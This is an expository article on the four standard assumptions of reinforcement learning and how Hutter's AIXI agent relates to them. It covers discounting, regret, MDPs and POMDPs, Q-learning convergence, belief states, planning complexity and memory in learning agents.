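# The standard assumptions of reinforcement learning, and which of them AIXI drops

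## The learning problem, the four assumptions and the agent AIXI

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well in an environment it does not know. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows it the right behaviour, so it has to find out by trial and error which ways of acting bring the most reward in the long run. Programs have learned backgammon, video games and helicopter flight this way.

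Most theorems in reinforcement learning hold only under convenient assumptions about the environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) lists four typical ones: the agent sees the full state of its environment, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can recover from any mistake, and the environment is computable, meaning that a computer program could in principle reproduce its behaviour. The thesis belongs to general reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to make as few such assumptions as possible. The theory centres on AIXI, an agent introduced in 2000 by Marcus Hutter, who supervised the thesis. AIXI is a mathematical definition of how an agent with unlimited computing power might act when it starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment, and no computer can run it.

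Ordinary reinforcement learning and the theory of AIXI use the same terms for the learning problem, and the four assumptions can be stated exactly only in those terms.

### The loop of action and percept

The agent and the environment interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the actions are motor movements and outgoing data, and the observations are readings from its cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

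The history is the full record of what has happened so far:

$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ maps each history to probabilities over the next action, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ maps each history and action to probabilities over the next percept, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, the one the agent actually faces, and $\nu$ for any candidate. Together a policy and an environment fix how likely each history is:

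$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

Expected values under this distribution carry the symbol $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$.

These definitions allow a percept to depend on something the agent did a million steps ago. The only restriction is that it may not depend on future actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the deterministic case as two Turing machines (idealised computers) that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape, so the environment can keep track of things that the agent never sees.

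If the agent knew $\mu$, its task would be planning, which can take a lot of computation but has a clear definition of the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know $\mu$ and has only a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments. A policy that gets a lot of reward in one candidate may get little in another. Leike deliberately leaves open how a policy should trade off reward between candidates, because there is no agreed definition of "optimal" for a large class.

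### Discounting, value and regret

An agent that never stops can collect an infinite sum of rewards, and infinite sums are awkward to compare. The usual remedy is a discount function: a sequence of non-negative weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ with a finite total, by which one multiplies the rewards. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of this remaining weight:

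$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plans only that far ahead misjudges a policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$.

In practice nearly everyone uses geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a fixed factor $\gamma$ below 1. Then $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, and the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is $\gamma^k$, which does not depend on $t$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the condition is $0.99^k \le 0.01$. This gives $k \ge \ln 0.01 / \ln 0.99 \approx 458.2$, so the effective horizon is 459 steps at every time $t$.

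*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical problems in applied reinforcement learning, uses "effective horizon" in a second sense, for $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps in the same example. It treats $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each step, so 100 is the average length of a process that ends with probability 0.01 at each step. About 37 per cent of the discount weight still lies ahead at step 100, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

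Other discount functions let the horizon grow as the agent ages. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is roughly $99t$. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, found this kind of discounting appealing because people of age $k$ seem to plan at most about $k$ years ahead. He regarded geometric discounting as no real solution, since it fixes a horizon in advance. The choice of discount function matters because a loss that takes 10,000 steps to repair is nearly total for an agent with a horizon of 459 steps but trivial for one with a horizon of ten million.

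The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a given history, is the expected, discounted and normalised future reward:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\!\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \dots}{\Gamma_t} \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right].$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ puts values on the same scale as rewards, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, values do too. A policy that receives 0.5 at every step has value 0.5 at every step, and one that receives nothing now and 1 forever after has value 0.99 if $\gamma = 0.99$. Under geometric discounting, the value obeys a recursion that is a form of the Bellman equation: it equals the expectation of $(1-\gamma)\, r_t + \gamma V_\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$, a weighted average of the next reward and the value after the resulting history. The optimal value $V_\nu^*$ is the highest that any policy can reach, and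 an optimal policy reaches it after every history.

Regret measures performance differently. It is the expected reward lost, up to step $m$, against the best policy for the true environment:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \sup_{\pi'} G_m(\pi', \mu) - G_m(\pi, \mu), \quad \text{where } G_m(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[r_1 + \dots + r_m].$$

Rewards are not discounted here. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another pays 1 with probability 0.5. Someone who always plays the worse machine earns 0.1 less per step on average than they would on the better one, so their regret is 100 after 1,000 steps and grows linearly. Someone who tries both and plays the worse one ever more rarely can bring the average loss per step down toward zero, which makes the regret sublinear in $m$. Researchers commonly call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in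 all of them.

An agent can do well by value and badly by regret. Value measures the future reward the agent can expect from the history it has reached, while regret compares its reward with the best it could have earned from the start. Suppose an agent makes one irreversible mistake, after which every action earns 0 forever. From then on its value and the optimal value are both 0, so it is acting optimally, but its regret grows at every step. Much of the difficulty with permanent mistakes depends on which standard one applies.

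### Visible and hidden states

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment in which the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1} a_t).$$

Once the agent has the last observation in an MDP, the earlier history is irrelevant, so the literature calls these observations states. The slot machines above are the smallest case, an MDP with one state.

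The definition is easy to violate. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports experiments on a grid of tiles where the agent observes four bits, one for each neighbouring tile, that indicate whether there is a wall there. The grid would be an MDP if the agent observed its exact position. But four bits allow only 16 different observations, so many tiles on any sizeable grid look identical, and what happens after a move depends on which of them the agent is on.

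A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers such cases. It has a set $\mathcal{S}$ of hidden states, an initial state $s_0$, a transition rule $\nu'(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)$ that gives the probability of the next state, and a percept rule $\nu''(e_k \mid s_k)$ that gives the probability of what the agent receives there. To find the probability of a series of percepts, given the actions, one sums over all the paths that the hidden state might have taken:

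$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{s_1, \dots, s_t} \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu'(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)\, \nu''(e_k \mid s_k).$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. Researchers usually take $\mathcal{S}$ to be finite. Without that condition the definition excludes nothing at all, and the proof is short. Take any environment $\nu$ whatever and let the states be the histories:

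- The initial state is the empty history.
- When the agent takes action $a$ in state $h$, the next state is the longer history $hae$, with probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$.
- In a state that ends in $e$, the agent receives the percept $e$ with certainty.

For a given series of actions and percepts, the only path of states with nonzero probability is the growing history itself. The sum therefore reduces to a single product, $\prod_k \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$, which is the probability $\nu$ originally assigned. So every environment is a POMDP with infinitely many states.

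Using the whole history as the state makes states useless for learning that relies on repetition. The history grows with every step, so each state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, as Hutter noted in 2000. With two actions and two percepts, there are $4^{10}$ possible histories of length 10, over a million, and none can occur twice.

An agent with a perfect memory knows its own history, so in this construction nothing is hidden from it, and the result could equally well be called an infinite MDP. Gazi and colleagues make this point from an applied perspective, noting that taking the whole history as the state always gives Markov dynamics, though the representation may be far too large to use. The Markov property is therefore no real restriction as long as the states can be chosen freely. The usual theory is restrictive because it also requires that the states be few and that the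 latest observation reveal them.

### The four assumptions

Leike sets out the four assumptions in a short table, with one line of explanation for each.

| Assumption | Leike's gloss |
|---|---|
| Full observability | the agent needs no memory to act optimally |
| Finite state | the environment has only finitely many states |
| Ergodicity | the agent can recover from any mistakes |
| Computability | the environment is computable |

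The first gloss applies to an agent that already has the optimal policy. An agent that is still learning needs memory even in an MDP, since what it has learned so far depends on much more than the last observation. The third gloss is an informal summary. Ergodicity has several formal definitions, which differ in what the agent must be able to return from and how easily.

The Atari 2600 video games, long a standard test for learning algorithms, illustrate the case where all four assumptions hold. Leike points out that most of the games are MDPs if one combines the last four screen images into one observation. The console has 128 bytes of memory, so there are at most $256^{128}$ states. This number is finite, but it has 309 digits, far too many states for an algorithm that has to visit every one. When the player loses, the game starts again, so no mistake is final. Each game is also a computer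 program. A robot working in a city meets the first three assumptions poorly or not at all, because it cannot see around corners, never encounters quite the same situation twice, and can make mistakes it may not recover from, such as driving off a bridge.

The thesis is inconsistent about the fourth assumption, computability. In the text, Leike introduces the table as a list of typical assumptions that he does not make, but in the caption he writes that the thesis does make this one. The caption is more accurate. Many of the results need only a countable class of environments that contains the true one, and for these the environment need not be computable. But the chapters on how hard AIXI is to compute, and on several agents in one world, do assume a computable environment. It is therefore misleading to describe general reinforcement learning as the theory that abandons all four assumptions.

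Other authors list the assumptions differently. In 2000 Hutter wrote that his approach does not assume stationarity (rules that stay the same over time), the Markov property or complete access to the environment's state. Aslanides and colleagues name the Markov, ergodic and full-observability assumptions as the ones to drop. The most recent restatement, in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives stationarity, ergodicity, and Markovian dynamics and rewards as examples of what standard frameworks assume and AIXI does not. None of these lists includes computability of the environment as an assumption to drop.

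The table leaves out stationarity, the assumption that an environment's rules stay fixed, but the finite-state assumption mostly covers it. If the rules change over time, one can include the current time in the state, and the enlarged environment then has fixed rules. It also has infinitely many states, because the time never repeats. Dropping the finite-state assumption therefore also allows for rules that change over time.

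Outside this area of theory, researchers commonly use the assumptions. Gazi and colleagues, like Hutter, begin with environments that may depend on the whole history, then observe that researchers develop and analyse most methods under additional structural assumptions.

### Building AIXI

If the agent knows the true environment $\mu$, a calculation called expectimax gives the best action. It lays out all possible futures as a tree and works back from the last step to the present, averaging over percepts where the environment moves and taking the maximum over actions where the agent moves. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and claims no originality for it.

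When $\mu$ is unknown, the agent has only a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments. For AIXI, this class contains all lower semicomputable environments, which include every computable environment and some others. An environment is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its probabilities from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. The class is countable because programs are finite strings and can all be listed.

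Next the agent needs prior weights, one for each candidate, to express how plausible it is before any experience. AIXI gives an environment $\nu$ the weight

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. This is Occam's razor in numerical form, and the number has a concrete meaning, for $2^{-n}$ is the chance that $n$ tosses of a fair coin spell out one particular program of $n$ bits. The scheme goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. The weights depend somewhat on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, so it is safer to say that they are about $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

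The third ingredient is the mixture $\xi$, the average of all the candidates under these weights:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Formally, $\xi$ behaves like one more environment. Learning happens inside it through Bayes' rule, which raises or lowers each candidate's weight after every percept in proportion to how well that candidate predicted the percept.

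AIXI is the policy that maximises value in $\xi$:

$$\pi_\xi^* = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi.$$

In other words, one takes AIμ and puts $\xi$ where $\mu$ stood.

A toy case shows how such an agent behaves. The class contains just two environments, with shortest programs of 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 after normalization. In both environments, action B always gives a reward of 0.65. Action A gives either 1 or 0, and the probability of 1 is 0.5 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the other. In the mixture, A has an expected reward of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 \approx 0.633$, so an agent with only one step picks B. An agent with two steps does better to start with A. If A gives 1, the weight of the second environment rises from 0.33 to 0.47, the expected reward of A rises to 0.689, and the agent picks A again. If A gives 0, the agent switches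 to B. The expected total is 1.308, against 1.30 for playing B twice. The agent explores without being told to, because what it may learn in the first step adds more expected reward than the 0.017 it gives up by not starting with B.

Genewein and colleagues describe the same effect in AIXI itself, which explores as long as it expects the information to increase its total reward and stops when it is sufficiently certain. It may still explore too little.

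Hutter's own formula writes the whole construction in one line. With a lifespan of $m$ steps and no discounting, AIXI's action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_t + \dots + r_m) \sum_{p \,:\, U(p, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal Turing machine, and the last sum runs over all programs $p$ that turn the agent's actions into exactly this series of percepts, each weighted by 2 to the minus its length. The series includes the percepts the agent has already received, so a program that fails to reproduce them contributes nothing. The bracket contains the rewards still to come, and the alternating maxima and sums form the expectimax tree. The last sum runs over deterministic programs, whereas the earlier definition of $\xi$ averaged over probabilistic environments with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$;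 Leike treats the two forms as equivalent. He also replaces the fixed lifespan with a discount function.

A convergence theorem supports replacing $\mu$ with $\xi$. Hutter showed that if $\mu$ is computable, the expected sum over all time of the squared differences between the predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu$ is less than $K(\mu) \ln 2$ plus a constant. For an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, this bound is about 693 plus the constant. Because the total is finite even over an endless life, the errors must shrink toward zero. The theorem covers only predictions along the history that actually unfolds, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent never takes. This gap matters a great deal for an agent, which may perfectly predict the results of the actions it usually takes and still be wrong about all the others.

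Hutter presented the agent in April 2000 as the AIξ model, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He used "credits" in place of rewards and acknowledged from the start that the agent is uncomputable. His introduction of January 2003 calls it AIXI. Usage still varies. Aslanides and colleagues write AIξ for the optimal policy in any mixture and reserve AIXI for the universal one, as does *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies the name AIXI to a mixture over any countable class. The difference matters here because a mixture over finite, ergodic MDPs would restore all four assumptions, and only the agent with the universal class drops the first three.

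Hutter advertised AIXI as free of parameters. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the more careful phrase "nearly parameter-free". One still has to choose the universal Turing machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and a lifespan or discount function. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI by construction earns the highest expected reward averaged over all environments under its own prior weights, but it does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

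The table compares AIXI with the four assumptions. A trap (third row) is a part of the environment that yields poor reward and that the agent can never leave.

| Assumption | What AIXI does with it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Full observability | drops it | Percepts may depend on the whole history, and the agent remembers all of it. |
| Finite state | drops it | Histories take the place of states, and no history occurs twice. |
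| Ergodicity | drops it | The class includes environments with traps. |
| Computability | both | AIXI keeps it for the true environment and gives it up for the agent, which no program can compute. |

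## Full observability: when the latest observation is enough

An MDP has the Markov property and is fully observable. The Markov property means that some state of the environment summarises the past, so that given this state and the next action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Full observability means that the agent sees this state. Unlike the Markov property, full observability depends on the agent's sensors as well as the environment, so an environment can have the Markov property even if the agent's observations do not.

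*Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes a POMDP with very few hidden states in which the latest observation is still not enough. A cart has to drive to a loading point and then bring its load back to an unloading point. The cart's position and whether it is loaded together form a Markov state, since nothing else about the past affects what happens next. But the cart cannot see whether it is loaded, so halfway along the track it receives the same observation on the way out and on the way back, although it should drive in opposite directions.

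### Bellman's equation over states

Suppose the agent does see the state, and discounting is geometric. Two histories that end in the same state then have the same possible futures with the same probabilities, so the optimal value after both is the same, and one can write it as a function of the state. Most of the literature on MDPs works with a function $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It also leaves out the normalisation, so with rewards between 0 and 1 these values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Bellman's equation relates each value to the values of the possible next states:

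$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. With 100 states and 4 actions, this is a system of 400 equations in 400 unknowns, no matter how long the agent runs.

One can solve the system by putting any initial guess into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, build on the fact that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. This bound holds because averaging over next states cannot increase the largest error, and the average is then multiplied by $\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes bring the largest error below one per cent of its initial value.

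An agent can therefore act optimally by taking an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. This rule does not refer to the past, so the agent needs no memory to act optimally, as Leike says of full observability. But the rule depends on geometric discounting. Gazi and colleagues note that the optimal policy in an MDP with a fixed end generally changes over time. An agent with one step left should take a small reward now, while one with a hundred steps left may do better to pass it up. The optimal policy can also change over time under a discount function such as $1/t^2$, which makes the agent plan further ahead as it ages. In these cases the agent needs to know the current time step as well as the latest observation.

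### Q-learning and the conditions for its convergence

Bellman's equation contains $P$ and $r$, which a learning agent does not know. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates $Q^*$ from experience without estimating $P$ at all. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Whenever it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receives $r_t$ and arrives in $s_{t+1}$, it changes the entry for that pair:

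$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha_t)\, Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t \left[ r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s_{t+1},a') \right].$$

The step size $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, with a single observed next state in place of the average over possible next states.

The convergence theorem, in the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, says that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under these conditions:

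- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and $\gamma$ is below 1.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The agent takes every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair of state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$th visit to a pair meets the last condition, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit while the sum of the squares is $\pi^2/6$. The infinite sum lets the estimates recover from any starting values, and the finite sum of squares makes the random noise in them shrink to zero.

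The agent may choose its actions by any rule that keeps the visits going indefinitely. This freedom is a large part of the algorithm's appeal, but the theorem covers only the table, not how much reward the agent loses while learning. An agent cannot visit a state infinitely often if it has no way back to it, so this requirement also restricts the environment.

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) makes it easy to see where the Markov property comes in. The proof uses the agent's record to construct an artificial MDP, the action-replay process. When action $a$ is taken in state $s$ of this process, it picks an earlier occasion on which the agent took $a$ in $s$, at random with weights that depend on the step sizes, and moves to the state that followed. The optimal values of this artificial MDP are exactly the current entries of the table. The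 proof then shows that the artificial MDP's transition probabilities converge to the true ones.

The artificial probability of a next state $s'$ is a running weighted average of numbers, one for each time the agent takes $a$ in $s$. The number is 1 if the agent arrives in $s'$ and 0 if it does not. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proved in 1951 that such an average converges to $P(s' \mid s,a)$ if each number has that expected value. In an MDP, each number has that expected value regardless of what happened before the visit. Without the Markov property, the chance of reaching $s'$ could depend on how the agent got to $s$, and the average could converge to a mix of these chances that depends on how the agent usually behaves. Before it can update the average, the agent needs full observability to know which entry of the table to change.

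### Two rooms that look alike

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan use an environment with two states and a single observation to show how badly an agent can do when its latest observation doesn't reveal the state. In a slightly adapted version, an agent is in one of two identical-looking rooms, each with a left and a right lever. The left lever is correct in the first room, and the right lever is correct in the second. Pulling the correct lever gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other room, while pulling the wrong one gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is.

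If the agent could see which room it was in, it would earn 1 at every step. But the observation is always the same, so a deterministic memoryless policy has to pull the same lever forever. Always pulling left earns 1 at most once, after which the agent stays in the second room and earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the normalised value from the previous section, this is worth at most 0.01. A memoryless policy can do much better by choosing at random. If it pulls left with probability $p$, it earns $2p(1-p)$ per step in the long run, which peaks at 0.5 when $p = \tfrac12$. A deterministic policy that reacts to the last reward, pulling left after a 1 and right after a 0, earns two thirds per step in the long run.

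The agent can solve the task with one bit of memory, by remembering which lever it pulled last and pulling the other one. It may get the first pull wrong, but after that it receives a reward of 1 at every step, so the policy is worth at least 0.99. In the original version, the rewards are $R$ and $-R$, and Singh and colleagues point out that the loss from confusing two states grows without bound as $R$ increases. An algorithm for MDPs is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to do only slightly worse when the observations are only slightly incomplete.

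They also worked out what Q-learning does in a POMDP if the agent treats observations as states and explores by a fixed random policy. The table still converges, but to a solution of Bellman's equation in which the rewards and transitions are averages over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent is in each. Suppose the agent in the two rooms explores by pulling left with probability 0.6. It then leaves the first room more quickly than the second, so it spends 40 per cent of its time in the first. The average reward is 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no normalisation, the table converges to 60 for right and 59.8 for left. An agent that follows this table will always pull right and collect a total reward of at most 1. If it had explored with the opposite bias, it would have learned to prefer left. In an MDP, the exploration policy has no influence on the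 final table.

These are worst cases. Peshkin and colleagues report that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable environments, especially when the learning algorithm relies less on Bellman's equation. Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is still NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

### Belief states

A more systematic remedy is for the agent to keep track of how likely each hidden state is. Write $b(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ given the history so far, and call the whole distribution $b$ the agent's belief. Suppose the agent takes action $a$. Before the next percept arrives, the probability that the new state is $s'$ is $\sum_s \nu'(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$, where $\nu'$ is the transition rule. The Markov property makes this sum correct, because without it the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ could also depend on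 earlier events. Then the percept $e$ arrives. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each $s'$ by $\nu''(e \mid s')$, the chance of that percept in $s'$, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\nu''(e \mid s') \sum_s \nu'(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} \nu''(e \mid s'') \sum_s \nu'(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}.$$

In the two rooms, an agent that starts out believing each room is equally likely and pulls left knows, without seeing anything, that it is now in the second room. The lever moves it there if it was in the first room and leaves it there if it was already in the second. For the same reason, remembering the last pull is enough to know which room it is in.

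Suppose the passage between the rooms jams one time in ten, the agent hears a hum with probability 0.8 in the first room and 0.2 in the second, and we ignore any information from the rewards. After the agent pulls left, the probability of the first room is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, and that of the second is 0.95. If it then hears the hum, we multiply each probability by the chance of a hum in that room, which gives $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$ and $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.17 for the first room and 0.83 for the second.

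The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP is fully observable because the agent can compute its own belief. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard reference for this approach. But even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, because $b$ can put any probability between 0 and 1 on the first. A table of values over beliefs would therefore need infinitely many entries.

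To compute the update, the agent must also know the model, which consists of the hidden states, the starting state, the transition rule and the percept rule. An agent in an MDP could estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often one state follows another, but an agent in a POMDP can't do this because it never sees the hidden states. It can try to fit a model to its percepts, but Singh and colleagues objected that such methods usually take the number of hidden states as given and may need a lot of data. Anything the agent learns about how to act before the estimates are accurate enough is wasted.

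### How hard planning becomes

Even with a perfect model, hidden states make planning much harder. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) compares planning with and without them. If an MDP has at most $K$ states, $K$ actions and $K$ steps, planning takes on the order of $K^4$ operations, or a hundred million for $K = 100$. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning for POMDPs of the same size is PSPACE-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, a class that includes all NP problems. The result holds even if the rules never change and each hidden state always produces the same observation, and similar results hold for approximate planning.

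It is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a POMDP with non-negative costs has a strategy that is certain to avoid every cost for a given number of steps. This is true even when the number of steps is no larger than the number of states, as *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) recounts.

Over infinite horizons, some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* derives this for infinite-horizon total reward and long-run average reward from a result about probabilistic automata, which are finite machines that read a string of letters and change state at random after each one. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine accept with high probability. An agent that receives no information faces the same problem, with actions as the letters, because it has to commit to a string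 of actions in advance. An appendix to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) reviews this case and notes that even some approximate versions of the problem are undecidable in general.

Discounting weakens these results. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent can compute the optimal value to within 0.01 with a finite search 459 steps ahead. But with two actions and two percepts, the search tree has $4^{459}$ branches, a number with 277 digits. For a discounted agent that accepts a small error, the problem is therefore decidable, but the amount of computation is still an obstacle.

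Some classes of POMDPs are easier to plan in. *Revelations* (2024) proves that many objectives become decidable if the environment reveals its hidden state from time to time, though small extensions of these classes make them undecidable again. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, as its title indicates, is about planning in quasipolynomial time when the agent can work out the hidden state from what it has seen. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Both results concern planning with a known model.

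Suppose the last $k$ actions and observations always determine the hidden state. Then the agent can treat this window of $k$ steps as the state. The next percept depends only on the window and the next action, and together with the old window they determine the next one, so the windows form an ordinary finite MDP. Learning algorithms for MDPs keep their guarantees here, and the agent doesn't need to know what the hidden states are. However, the number of windows can be as large as $(|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{O}|)^k$, so efficient learning requires a small $k$. With 4 actions and 16 observations, there can be up to 4,096 windows for $k = 2$ and about 17 million for $k = 4$.

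### Memory in practice

The best-known use of such a window is in the Atari agents that DeepMind published in 2015. Their algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and its input is the last four screen images. A single image of *Pong* shows the ball and both paddles but not which way the ball is moving, so even a complete view of the screen is not a Markov state. Several consecutive images supply the missing information, except in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Leike names as the only game in the standard collection that stays partially observable. DQN reached at least 75 per cent of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. The convergence theorem does not apply to DQN because it requires a table, and Leike knew of no guarantee for neural networks.

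A window of fixed length fails when the agent needs to know something that happened before the window began. In Leike's example, a shopper at the supermarket can't see what is missing at home. Peshkin and colleagues give the agent a few bits of external memory, which it observes and can set or clear with extra actions. The cart needs only one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears when it reaches the load. It drives toward the load while the bit is set and back while the bit is clear. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the enlarged problem is optimal for the original one, although the agent still has to find it.

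Recurrent neural networks do something similar. They keep an internal state and update it at each step from its old value and the new observation. Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone showed in 2015 that a version of DQN with such a network can play the Atari games from one image at a time. When Leike reviewed this work in 2016, it was unclear whether such networks could learn to connect events far apart in time.

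Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, have since put learned internal states on a firmer theoretical footing. In their setting, observations and rewards may depend on the whole history. A chatbot is their example, since a user's "yes" means nothing without the conversation that led up to it. The agent has an internal state $z_t$ from a finite set. At each step it draws a new $z_t$, with probabilities that depend on the old internal state, the last action and the new observation, and then chooses an action on the basis of $z_t$ alone. A vector of parameters $\theta$ controls both rules, and $\pi_\theta$ is the joint probability of the new internal state and the action. The theorem gives the gradient of $J(\theta)$, the expected total reward over an episode of $H$ steps:

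$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} (r_t + \dots + r_H)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\right].$$

The formula holds without the Markov property. The probability of an episode is a product of factors from the agent and factors from the environment. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they do not contain $\theta$, however they depend on the past. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own episodes and change $\theta$ in the direction that increases reward. Q-learning does rely on the Markov property, because it uses its estimate for the next state to correct its estimate for the current one.

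On five non-Markovian tasks, the resulting algorithm compared favourably with two methods that train their internal state to predict observations. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning in an MDP. Kar and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks to zero, but the reward can still fall short of its maximum. Their bound on the average squared gradient after $K$ episodes scales roughly as $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$, so doubling the episode length $H$ requires about 128 times as many episodes to keep the same bound.

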